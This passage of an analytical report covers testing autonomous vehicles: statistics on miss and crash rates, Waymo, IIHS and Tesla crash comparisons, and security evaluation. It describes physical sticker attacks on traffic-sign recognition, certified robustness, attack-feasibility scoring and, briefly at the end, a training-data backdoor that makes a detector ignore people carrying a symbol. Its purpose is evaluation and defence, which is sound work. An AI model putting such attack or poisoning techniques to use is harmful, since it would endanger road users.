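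The Dagstuhl participants disagreed about whether it is acceptable for a company to remove the safety driver while it is still collecting evidence. Some argued that nobody could sell a driverless car without showing that it works without a driver. Others suspected a marketing motive and wanted a safety driver throughout. Troubitsyna and colleagues also doubt that test miles can simply be added together, because weather, traffic and the safety driver's confidence vary from drive to drive. In a study cited by Popov and colleagues, Bishop and others argue that staged deployment is inevitable because any claim made before deployment has a real chance of being wrong. They offer a conservative Bayesian method for limiting the risk at each stage.

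### Simulating the dangerous moments

Most simulated driving is as uneventful as real driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and then corrects the result:

estimated collision rate = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (over collisions) true frequency of the situation ÷ its frequency in the simulation

where N is the number of simulated runs. For example, suppose that on 1 approach in 10,000 somebody steps out from behind a parked van at the worst moment, and that the shuttle hits half of these people. Ordinary simulation would need 2 million approaches to produce 100 collisions. If the simulator places such a person in every second run, 400 runs are enough. Each collision then has a weight of 1/10,000 ÷ 1/2, or 1/5,000, and the estimate is 100 ÷ 400 ÷ 5,000, or 1 collision in 20,000 approaches. Both methods give the same answer, but importance sampling needs 5,000 times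 fewer runs.

Published gains are of a similar size. A team at the University of Michigan reported in *Nature* in 2023 that training the simulated traffic to make dangerous manoeuvres made safety testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

The speed-up removes only the error that comes from having too few runs. If people step out from behind vans three times as often as the simulator assumes, the estimate is three times too low however many runs the testers add. If the simulated camera never gets dirty, the simulation will contain no collisions caused by dirt. Salako and Muhammad observe that these techniques typically need validated models, detailed data or fully specified prior beliefs. Testers can compare a simulator with reality for common events, such as ordinary braking at a crossing, but they have the fewest recordings of the rare events they most want to simulate.

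### Two channels and their shared errors

Redundancy seems to allow a much shorter test. If the shuttle has two independent detectors that each miss 1 person in 100, both miss the same person once in 10,000 demands. Testers could establish each detector's rate with 300 demands, instead of the 30,000 needed to establish the combined rate directly.

The saving disappears if both detectors tend to miss the same people. Suppose 1 demand in 100 occurs in heavy rain after dark, when each detector misses 90% of people, and each misses 1 in 1,000 otherwise. Each still has an overall miss rate of about 1%. But both fail together in 0.9 × 0.9 × 1% of all demands, or about 1 in 120, which is about 80 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. A test of 300 demands per detector would not reveal this unless the testers compared the misses.

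Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combinations of different detectors are generally more reliable than single ones. But they see no feasible way to validate that the detectors fail independently, and no strong reason to believe they do, because some scenes are hard for any detector. They mention the Cruise driverless car in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and doubt that any training set would have included such a case. Testers can always test the two detectors as one system, but they then need 30,000 demands again.

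Troubitsyna and colleagues report similar caution among the Dagstuhl participants, who considered diverse sensors promising but warned against claiming diversity without proof that the channels are sufficiently dissimilar. The participants did not resolve whether several weak learned components can make a strong system, or how to settle conflicts between a component and its monitor.

The multiplication is easier to defend when one channel is so simple that it may contain no faults. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a conventional emergency stop is free of design faults. Even if a faulty stop would fail whenever the detector does, the pair would fail on only 1% of the detector's misses on average. This argument also holds in rain, because the weather does not affect whether a design fault exists. But the emergency stop must cover every relevant danger, including people who approach from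 the side. Bloomfield and Rushby note that conventional navigation equipment can keep a drone inside a permitted volume of air, whereas a guard for a car has to recognise other road users and usually needs machine learning itself.

### When demands, software and streets change

**Demands come in clusters.** If the shuttle's 30,000 demands come from 300 days with 100 demands each, demands on the same day share the weather, the light and the state of the camera. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, a common rule of thumb is to divide the sample by 1 + 99 × 0.05, which leaves the equivalent of about 5,000 independent demands. The test then supports a claim of 1 miss in 1,700, instead of the 1 in 10,000 it would support if all the demands were independent.

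*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests in which one failure changes the probability of the next. More recently, Salako and Muhammad calculated that if the assessor has any doubt that the tests are independent, worst-case confidence first rises as successes accumulate but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures may only mean that the system has been in easy conditions the whole time.

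**The software changes.** Strictly speaking, a test applies only to the version tested. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles a new version needs after the old one has driven 69 million without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch. The number can be higher because the assessor had strong direct reasons to trust the old version and trusts the new one only by comparison. A company that updates its software every month would need very good evidence that each update does no harm.

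**Conditions change.** The same calculation applies if the shuttle moves to another city, and the problem can also arise on a fixed route. Suppose that only 300 of the shuttle's 30,000 demands were in rain after dark. Even with no misses, those 300 support a claimed miss rate of only 1 in 100 for those conditions. If such conditions make up a tenth of demands in winter, the overall winter miss rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 without contradicting the test. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to periods between significant changes in software or surroundings.

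### Can anyone guarantee a learned component?

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) conclude in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees. Mathematical proofs do not scale to large networks, and test methods borrowed from ordinary software only measure how much of a network the tests have activated. A neuron has no clear meaning, so this measure may have nothing to do with safety. Although an ordinary program may be perfect, a neural network seems unlikely to be, because its failures are so easy to find.

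They propose to guarantee a statistical limit instead. The quantity to limit is the generalisation error:

error = Σ (over possible inputs) probability of the input in service × (1 if the network is wrong, 0 if it is right)

If each input is one demand, the network's error rate is its failure rate per demand. Better training or a better network design can reduce part of this error. Another part remains with any network, because people label some pictures differently and no single answer is right. Developers can reduce that part only by improving the data.

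Bloomfield and Rushby are more sceptical. They think learned components may not qualify for conservative Bayesian inference, because nobody understands them well enough to justify the prior confidence the method starts from. They would trust the network as little as possible and rely on simpler guards. Zhao and colleagues partly agree, since they suggest basing prior confidence on conventional safety subsystems that can stop the vehicle.

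Much of this disagreement depends on the failure rate being claimed. Testing can support a claim of 1 miss in 10,000 demands without a theory of neural networks. It takes 30,000 independent and representative demands without a miss, and the result covers one version of the software in one set of conditions. Zhao and colleagues also find modest claims feasible for farm and factory vehicles in restricted areas. With strong prior confidence, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure support a limit of one failure in 1,000 miles, while the simple formula requires about 3,000.

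The sceptics are right that testing cannot guarantee a rate of one failure in a billion hours for any kind of component. Engineers can sometimes change the task instead. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle on a dedicated track or on rails, where it would no longer need a sophisticated system to recognise pedestrians.

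## What do the crash records of driverless taxis show?

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a few million miles are enough for a first claim about a driverless fleet's injury rate. Waymo's taxis alone had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Their crashes are real outcomes, so they don't depend on a simulator or model driver. Comparing them with human crashes is harder, because companies have had to report minor scrapes that few human drivers would report.

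### The insurance institute's study

The most detailed independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas from July 2021 to December 2024.

Crash data on driverless taxis come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, which has required reports on automated vehicles since 2021. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the reports are mainly meant to notify the agency promptly of crashes so that it can respond to safety concerns, rather than to calculate crash rates. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact that might have caused damage, while human drivers typically have to call the police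 only if damage exceeds $1,000, and often don't even then.

NHTSA does not require companies to report their mileage, and Waymo is the only major operator that publishes its driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The data also include 41 fairly serious driverless crashes involving Cruise, a competitor, but the researchers could not calculate its crash rate without its mileage.

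Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They removed 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. Two more had unusable descriptions. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo, and in 64 of those the car had no human driver.

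Waymo's 64 crashes occurred in about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, over 222 billion miles. Both rates exclude motorway driving. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
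| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Austin is the exception, but its figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the figure is not evidence in either direction.

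Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's smaller difference reflects inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable, and the study's figures support this. In San Francisco, 53% of the human crashes in police records involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, where the legal threshold for reporting damage is only $300. San Francisco's records therefore probably lack many minor human crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate, though this is based on only five crashes.

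Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published how many miles Waymo's cars drove after dark, so the higher share does not show that they drive worse at night. If they drove half their miles in the dark, their crash rate would be lower at night than by day.

The largest uncertainty is which incidents to count. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in the final sample, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 80% higher than the human rate of 4.06. Counting only the 25 definite cases gives 0.5 per million miles, which is 88% lower than the human rate.

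As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. They conclude that their count is more likely to be too high than too low. The percentages don't quite support this, since they imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 counted. But an error of that size would hardly change the comparison.

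### Waymo's figures and its human benchmark

Waymo publishes its own comparison, based on the same federal reports. The edition with data to June 2026 covers 92 million miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
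| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. In Austin, the injury rate was 84% below the benchmark. The overall reduction in serious crashes has changed little as the fleet has grown. It was 94% after 220 million miles, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

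The company builds its benchmark in five steps:

1. It takes police crash reports and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates.
2. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, without motorways.
3. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each county where its taxis drive most.
5. For injury crashes, it adds an allowance for the 32% that, by a national estimate, never reach the police.

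A company's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the right comparison is the national rate of crashed vehicles, not the rate of crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the national total includes the miles of both. In 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles nationally and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

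Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the injury benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction from 82% to 74%. The allowance would be larger and less certain for crashes that cause only property damage. Waymo's page gives both 60% and 69.7% as the unreported share, which would mean multiplying the police figures by 2.5 or 3.3. Waymo avoids most of this problem by focusing on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags. It makes no allowance for unreported serious or airbag crashes, which, if anything, favours the human drivers.

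Location has an even larger effect in San Francisco. The IIHS study found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles there, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from location, because the IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its taxis drive. Waymo's rate of 0.67 in San Francisco is 47% below the IIHS figure and 90% below Waymo's benchmark. Adjusting for location is reasonable because crash rates vary from street to street, but it makes the 90% reduction depend heavily on a model of where human drivers crash.

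Some differences remain after the adjustment. The traffic estimates are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. The serious-injury figure also depends on police reports, and the company lists a case as "unknown" if it cannot get one.

### Roads, drivers, injuries and fault

Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. About a fifth of the human drivers' crashes, but none of Waymo's, happened on roads with limits above 45 mph. Severe crashes are less likely on slower roads, so some of the difference in injuries may be due to the roads rather than the driving.

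Both comparisons use the average for all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues consider this a useful baseline but say that beating it does not make a driverless fleet "safe". Waymo can simulate how NIEON, its reference model of an attentive driver, would respond in an emergency, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive.

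DSHR's Blog (2026) argues that a driverless taxi service should be compared with human-driven taxis. It cites a New York study in which taxi and hired-car drivers crashed a third less often than other drivers. If the same were true in the IIHS cities, the human rate would fall from 4.06 to 2.7, and Waymo's would still be 53% lower. Waymo replies that there is no public data on taxi drivers' crashes and miles across a wide range of outcomes.

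Injury counts also depend on how many people are in the car. Of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, 31 were empty. At least 81% of the crashes with an empty car caused no injury, compared with 55% of those with passengers. If both groups had the same rate of known or possible injuries as the crashes with passengers, the number of crashes with such injuries would have been about 29 instead of 21. The rate would still be about a third of the human rate. Waymo adds that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

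These rates count crashes regardless of fault. Teoh and colleagues thought that the Waymo car was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. In 28, it was stationary before the impact. Counting only crashes that the car caused would make Waymo look better, but it would also require judging fault in every crash involving human drivers used for comparison. It would also leave out any crashes that a blameless car provokes, which was the objection to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

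The IIHS data can be used to partly test that objection. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo car only 40% less often, and the 95% interval just includes no difference. Waymo's larger data set shows the same pattern, with 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 169. That is a 48% reduction, compared with 96% at intersections. So other drivers do not seem to hit these cars from behind more often than they hit each other, but the cars improve least on human driving in this type of crash.

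### Are there enough miles for a claim about deaths?

Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or one per 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 33% chance of the same result.

Waymo would need to drive 136 million miles without a fatal crash to claim, at 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate is no higher than the human rate, according to the sample-size formula. It would need 215 million miles with one fatal crash and 286 million with two. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, so it could make the claim if its cars had been in at most one fatal crash, including crashes that somebody else caused. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

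Showing that the cars prevent most deaths would require far more miles. To show that they reduce deaths by at least 80%, the fleet would have to drive about 680 million miles without a fatal crash. The 95% reduction in serious crashes makes fewer deaths likely, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with employees on board to monitor the cars. By January 2026 it had reported 14 crashes. Fortune (2026) gives about 700,000 paid miles up to November and an estimated 800,000 by mid-January. Using the 800,000 estimate, the rate is 17.5 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 29.

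Several news outlets compared such figures with police-reported human crashes. TechSpot, for instance, compared an earlier Tesla figure of one crash per 55,000 miles with one per 500,000 miles for human drivers. This comparison is flawed because Tesla's reports include very minor incidents, and because the human figure appears to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles, which would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

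The IIHS method would solve the first problem, but it requires descriptions of the crashes, which Tesla had withheld as confidential business information, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Robotaxi Faces Fresh Safety Concerns After 5 New Crashes*. If 17% of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough for a police report, the same share as for Waymo's driverless cars, the rate would be 3.0 per million, slightly below the human rate in Austin. If all 14 were, the rate would be five times the human rate.

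Waymo's unfiltered reports are more comparable with Tesla's. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* counted 1,267 of these reports in more than 125 million miles, or about 10 per million, which is at the lower end of Tesla's interval. But NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, just before Tesla's service began. Most of Waymo's reports date from before the change, when more crashes had to be reported, so Tesla's rate under the old rules would probably have been higher.

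The monitors also make the software look safer than it is, because they prevented an unknown number of crashes. But Tesla's remote operators have caused some crashes. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counts five with a remote operator in control and adds that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, which is unsurprising because the federal data contain only crashes. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* reports that Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over. In one of the five crashes, the car drove into a metal fence at 8 mph.

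The latest count is 43 crash reports, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. The cars' median speed before the crash was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph. Some newer crash descriptions are public, including two in Alvarez's (2026) *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* in which human drivers hit a stopped or parked Tesla.

Tesla now also publishes mileage. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* reports 3.1 million miles without an employee on board between 22 January and 18 October 2026. Dividing the 43 reports by this mileage would not give a valid crash rate, because many of the reports come from monitored trips, which the mileage excludes.

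Tesla reports no injuries on its unmonitored trips, compared with the 9.1 injury crashes it estimates human drivers would have caused. But it counts an injury only if the robotaxi made first contact, so it excluded a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and an occupant of the SUV went to hospital. In the IIHS study, a similar rule would have removed about five-sixths of Waymo's crashes. The comparison is meaningful only if Tesla's estimate for human drivers follows the same rule.

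Tesla also reports no airbag crashes, and estimates that human drivers would have had 4.1 over the same distance. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have about a 2% chance of having none, so this is modest evidence in Tesla's favour, provided the estimate suits the slow streets where the cars drive. The cars have driven far too few miles to judge their rate of serious-injury crashes, because human drivers would have had fewer than one over that distance by Waymo's benchmark.

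### What a list of crashes leaves out

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car detected the child and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, according to CBS News. NHTSA said the injuries were minor. The statistics list this as one injury crash, so readers can't tell from them whether the recognition function could have detected the child sooner or whether the decision function should have passed the SUV more slowly. Investigators need the car's own data to assess the two functions separately, as they did after the Tempe crash.

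Crash reports don't include near misses. A car that stops ten centimetres from a cyclist still adds to its operator's crash-free miles, as does one that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anybody. An operator could therefore have a low crash rate because its cars keep their distance or because other people keep getting out of their way.

The rates describe software that may no longer be in use. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions because, it says, splitting them would leave too few for each. The company said in an earlier update that its taxis drive more than 4 million miles a week, which at the average rate means about 2.7 injury crashes. A new version that was twice as dangerous would have about 5.4 a week, but the old version would also have five or more in about one week out of seven, so Waymo would need several weeks of data to detect the change. Crashes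 with serious injuries occur only about once in 90 million miles, or every five months at that mileage. A company that updates its software monthly would replace each version long before it could measure that version's rate of serious injuries.

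## How can security be quantified?

Crash rates and miss rates measure how a system performs when nobody is trying to mislead it. The illustrative shuttle's limit of 1 miss in 10,000 demands is an average over the people, clothes and light it encounters. Suppose the detector misses people only under one rare combination of pattern and lighting, which occurs on 1 demand in 10,000. Somebody who can reproduce that combination can make the detector miss every time. A test of 30,000 ordinary demands doesn't show whether anyone can do this, however well the shuttle performs.

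Protection against random faults does not ensure protection against attacks. Some vehicle computers run two processors in lockstep and compare their results, because a random fault rarely affects both in the same way. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) cites research showing that deliberately induced faults can defeat such processors, even ones certified to the strictest grade of ISO 26262. Random faults also tend to affect one vehicle at a time, whereas an attack that works on one shuttle will probably work on every shuttle with the same software.

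The specialists at the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar described safety as compositional and security as non-compositional, according to Troubitsyna and colleagues. Engineers can combine the failure rates of brakes and sensors in a fault tree, but two components that are each secure may be insecure together. For example, a radio may be allowed to send messages to a brake controller that trusts every message it receives. The difference is one of degree, since errors shared between components can also make fault trees inaccurate.

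### Attack success rate

The most direct measure is a simple ratio:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

The ratio means little unless testers state what the attacker wants, what the attacker can change, and how much the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the network in full. In a black-box test, the attacker often develops the attack on a different network and hopes it also works on the target.

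Most published rates come from research software, but *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested cars that people can buy. It covered four recent models from best-selling brands in the United States. It reproduced three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a camera, and developed each attack on two freely available detectors. The targets were stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car recognises both, so there were five car-and-sign pairs. Testing each pair with every attack and detector gave 30 combinations.

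The researchers ran each combination three times, driving towards the sign at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The attacks worked every time in two of the 30 combinations, both involving the same car's recognition of stop signs, and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. On research software, the reproduced attacks did about as well as the originals or better, so poor reproduction does not explain the difference.

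The 6.67% is a poor summary of the danger because it averages over attacks that a real attacker would discard. Two of the six attacks worked against the vulnerable car's stop-sign recognition, and an attacker who knew which ones would succeed every time. It is more useful to report that one of the five car-and-sign pairs had a reliable weakness and that none of the attacks tried on the other four worked. Even that rests on few runs, since three failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 63%.

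Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. Their estimate includes all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

### What changes when a car remembers signs

Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot, and these three cars still acted as if the sign were there. An attack therefore has to work only once to make such a car detect a false sign, but has to work during the whole approach to hide a real one.

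The usual laboratory score, an average over single frames, ignores this. Wang and colleagues propose two scores for the whole system. They divide the approach into n stretches of equal length and measure the success rate in each:

success in hiding a sign = Π (from i = 1 to n) hᵢ^(m/n)

success in faking a sign = 1 − Π (from i = 1 to n) (1 − aᵢ)^(m/n)

Here hᵢ is the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack hides a real sign, and aᵢ is the share in which it creates a false one. The car has m chances to memorise a sign, where m is the detection distance divided by the distance the car covers in the time it needs to memorise one.

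Suppose the illustrative shuttle can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to memorise it. At 5.6 metres per second, it has about 5.4 chances to do so. An attack that hides the sign in 80% of frames throughout the approach succeeds 30% of the time, whereas one that creates a false sign in 20% of frames succeeds 70% of the time.

The next table shows what the new score does to the three hiding attacks when the attacker has full knowledge of the network.

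| Attack | Average over frames | Whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ hid a stop sign in practically every frame beyond 25 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car that keeps earlier detections in memory would nearly always register the sign eventually. SIB was better at hiding signs than at faking them by the frame average, but by the new scores it faked a sign 87.6% of the time, about twice as often as it hid one.

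Memory cannot fully explain why the commercial cars resisted the attacks. The attacks fooled only one car, which has a memory, while the only car without one resisted them all. The formulas treat the stretches as independent, as Pai's formula does with images of airport signs, so the true rate of hiding is probably higher than the score.

By the researchers' own formula, the slow driving in the tests also favoured the cars, because a slower car has more chances to memorise a sign before reaching it. If a car detects signs from 50 metres and memorises them in one second, it has about 22 chances at 5 mph, and an attack that hides 90% of frames succeeds 9% of the time. At 25 mph, the car has between four and five chances, and the attack succeeds 62% of the time.

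### Changes that provably make no difference

An attack success rate covers only the attacks that testers tried. Certified robustness is an attempt to cover all attacks of a given kind. For a particular picture, engineers calculate a radius, and no change to the pixels smaller than that radius can alter the network's output. They usually measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

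One way to obtain a radius is randomised smoothing. A program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the network's most frequent answer. The radius is

r = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the share of copies that get the most frequent answer, p₂ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and the shuttle's detector reports a person in 95% of the copies and nobody in 5%, the radius is 0.82. As *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) notes, the radius tends to be large when the noise is strong and the network still strongly favours one answer.

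Another way is to build the network so that its output can change only slowly. If the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input, a network with two possible answers and an output of f has a certified radius of at least |f| ÷ K. This needs no noisy copies, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of such networks, explains that a certificate takes a single run of the network.

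A network's certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that it both classifies correctly and certifies at that radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the slow-changing design to two billion parameters and reported some of the best results so far.

| Picture collection | Radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 types) | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
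| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 types) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These radii are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of √3, or about 1.7, which is larger than any radius in the table. A sticker that covers 16 by 16 pixels and changes every value in them by half the range is a change of about 14. The percentages do not transfer to the shuttle, because sorting pictures into 1,000 types is harder than spotting a pedestrian, but they are very far from 1 failure in 10,000.

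A picture without a certificate may still withstand attack, so certified accuracy is a lower limit on how often the network withstands attacks of the given size. The network's accuracy under the attacks that testers try is an upper limit. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls the remaining gap between the two notable.

### Certificates against stickers

Researchers have developed separate certificates for stickers, which may change pixels completely but only in one small area. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, build on a method that works by covering parts of the picture:

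1. A program prepares a set of masks such that any sticker up to the assumed size fits completely under at least one of them.
2. It applies each mask in turn and checks whether the network's answer changes. A change may mean that the mask has hidden a sticker.
3. For each mask that changed the answer, it adds a second mask in every possible position. If the new answer stays the same throughout, the program returns it.

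A clean picture is certified if the network gives the right answer under every pair of masks. Earlier versions could not certify a picture that already carried a harmful sticker, which is the case that matters on the road. Zhou and colleagues can do this by using up to four masks, and achieved 35.1% certified accuracy on such ImageNet pictures with a sticker size of 16 pixels.

The guarantee holds only for the assumed kind of sticker. *CertMask* (2025), a related method, leaves stickers of unknown size to future work. A less demanding option is to guarantee only that the system gives a warning, but *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out that such systems often have to use their fallback. If the shuttle's fallback is to stop, anyone could trigger it with a sticker.

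### Does a certificate make a vehicle secure?

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certificates may offer more "security theater" than security. A certificate gives the distance, or radius, to the nearest picture with a different answer, but the current answer may already be wrong. A detector that reported an empty crossing for every picture would get an unlimited radius every time. A picture that has already been attacked can also receive a certificate. The paper adds that attackers who can see the certificates learn where to search, and that the usual radius does not cover changes such as rotating the picture.

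The objection about wrong answers is strongest once the vehicle is in service, where nobody knows the right answer. In a labeled test, certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so the detector that never reports anyone would fail on every picture with a person. But a good test result does not simply carry over to the road. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that classical certificates are local guarantees for individual inputs, so certifying a thousand test pictures does not certify the next one. For the shuttle, certified accuracy is useful for comparing detectors, but it cannot serve as a security level.

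### Grading the effort an attack needs

Car makers grade security using ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, which combines the feasibility of each attack with its impact to give a risk value from 1 to 5. For example, *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) gives a risk value of 3 both to a threat with moderate impact and high feasibility and to one with major impact and medium feasibility.

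The standard doesn't prescribe a way of rating feasibility but offers three examples. The most detailed one adds up points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
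| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 |

An attack's feasibility is high if its total is 13 or less, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low at 25 or more. *SoK* (2024), a survey of security in vehicle cameras, uses this method to rate attacks on the cameras.

If an expert needs five months, public information, easy access and specialised equipment to develop an attack on the illustrative shuttle, the total is 17 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 28, so feasibility is very low. If the expert then publishes the method and a proficient imitator needs only a week, the total falls to 1 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 9 and feasibility becomes high, although the shuttle has not changed.

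Breier and Hou found the same effect when they rated four ways of tampering with a vehicle's electronics. One of them could receive any of the four possible ratings, depending on what attackers already know and who has access to the vehicle. If its impact were major, its risk value would range from 1 to 4. The other two methods in the standard are more consistent, but only because they rate every attack that needs physical access as very low, whether the manufacturer has left a test port open or locked the keys in a hardened chip.

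Some of this variation is legitimate, because an attack becomes easier once it is published. A rating therefore needs a date and a named type of attacker, much as a miss rate needs an operational design domain. Breier and Hou would also give a component credit for resisting an attack only once there is evidence that it does. The points are still a matter of judgement. Breier and Hou cite industry critics who report that the method gives inconsistent results and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity in very different ways.

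### Tampering with hardware and training data

An attacker who gets inside the system does not need to manipulate the camera's input. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven used a mechanism for debugging, programming, starting, diagnosing or updating the device, and only four attacked a cryptographic calculation. A rating based on the strength of the encryption would not account for the easier methods of attack.

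An attacker might also tamper with the training data, adding pictures that teach the shuttle's detector to ignore anyone who carries a certain symbol. The detector would perform normally in a test of 30,000 demands in which nobody carries the symbol, but would miss everyone who does. Testers would need both the ordinary miss rate and the miss rate with the symbol, but they can measure the second only if they know what the symbol is. The radius of a certificate does not help, because it concerns changes to the detector's input, not to its training data.

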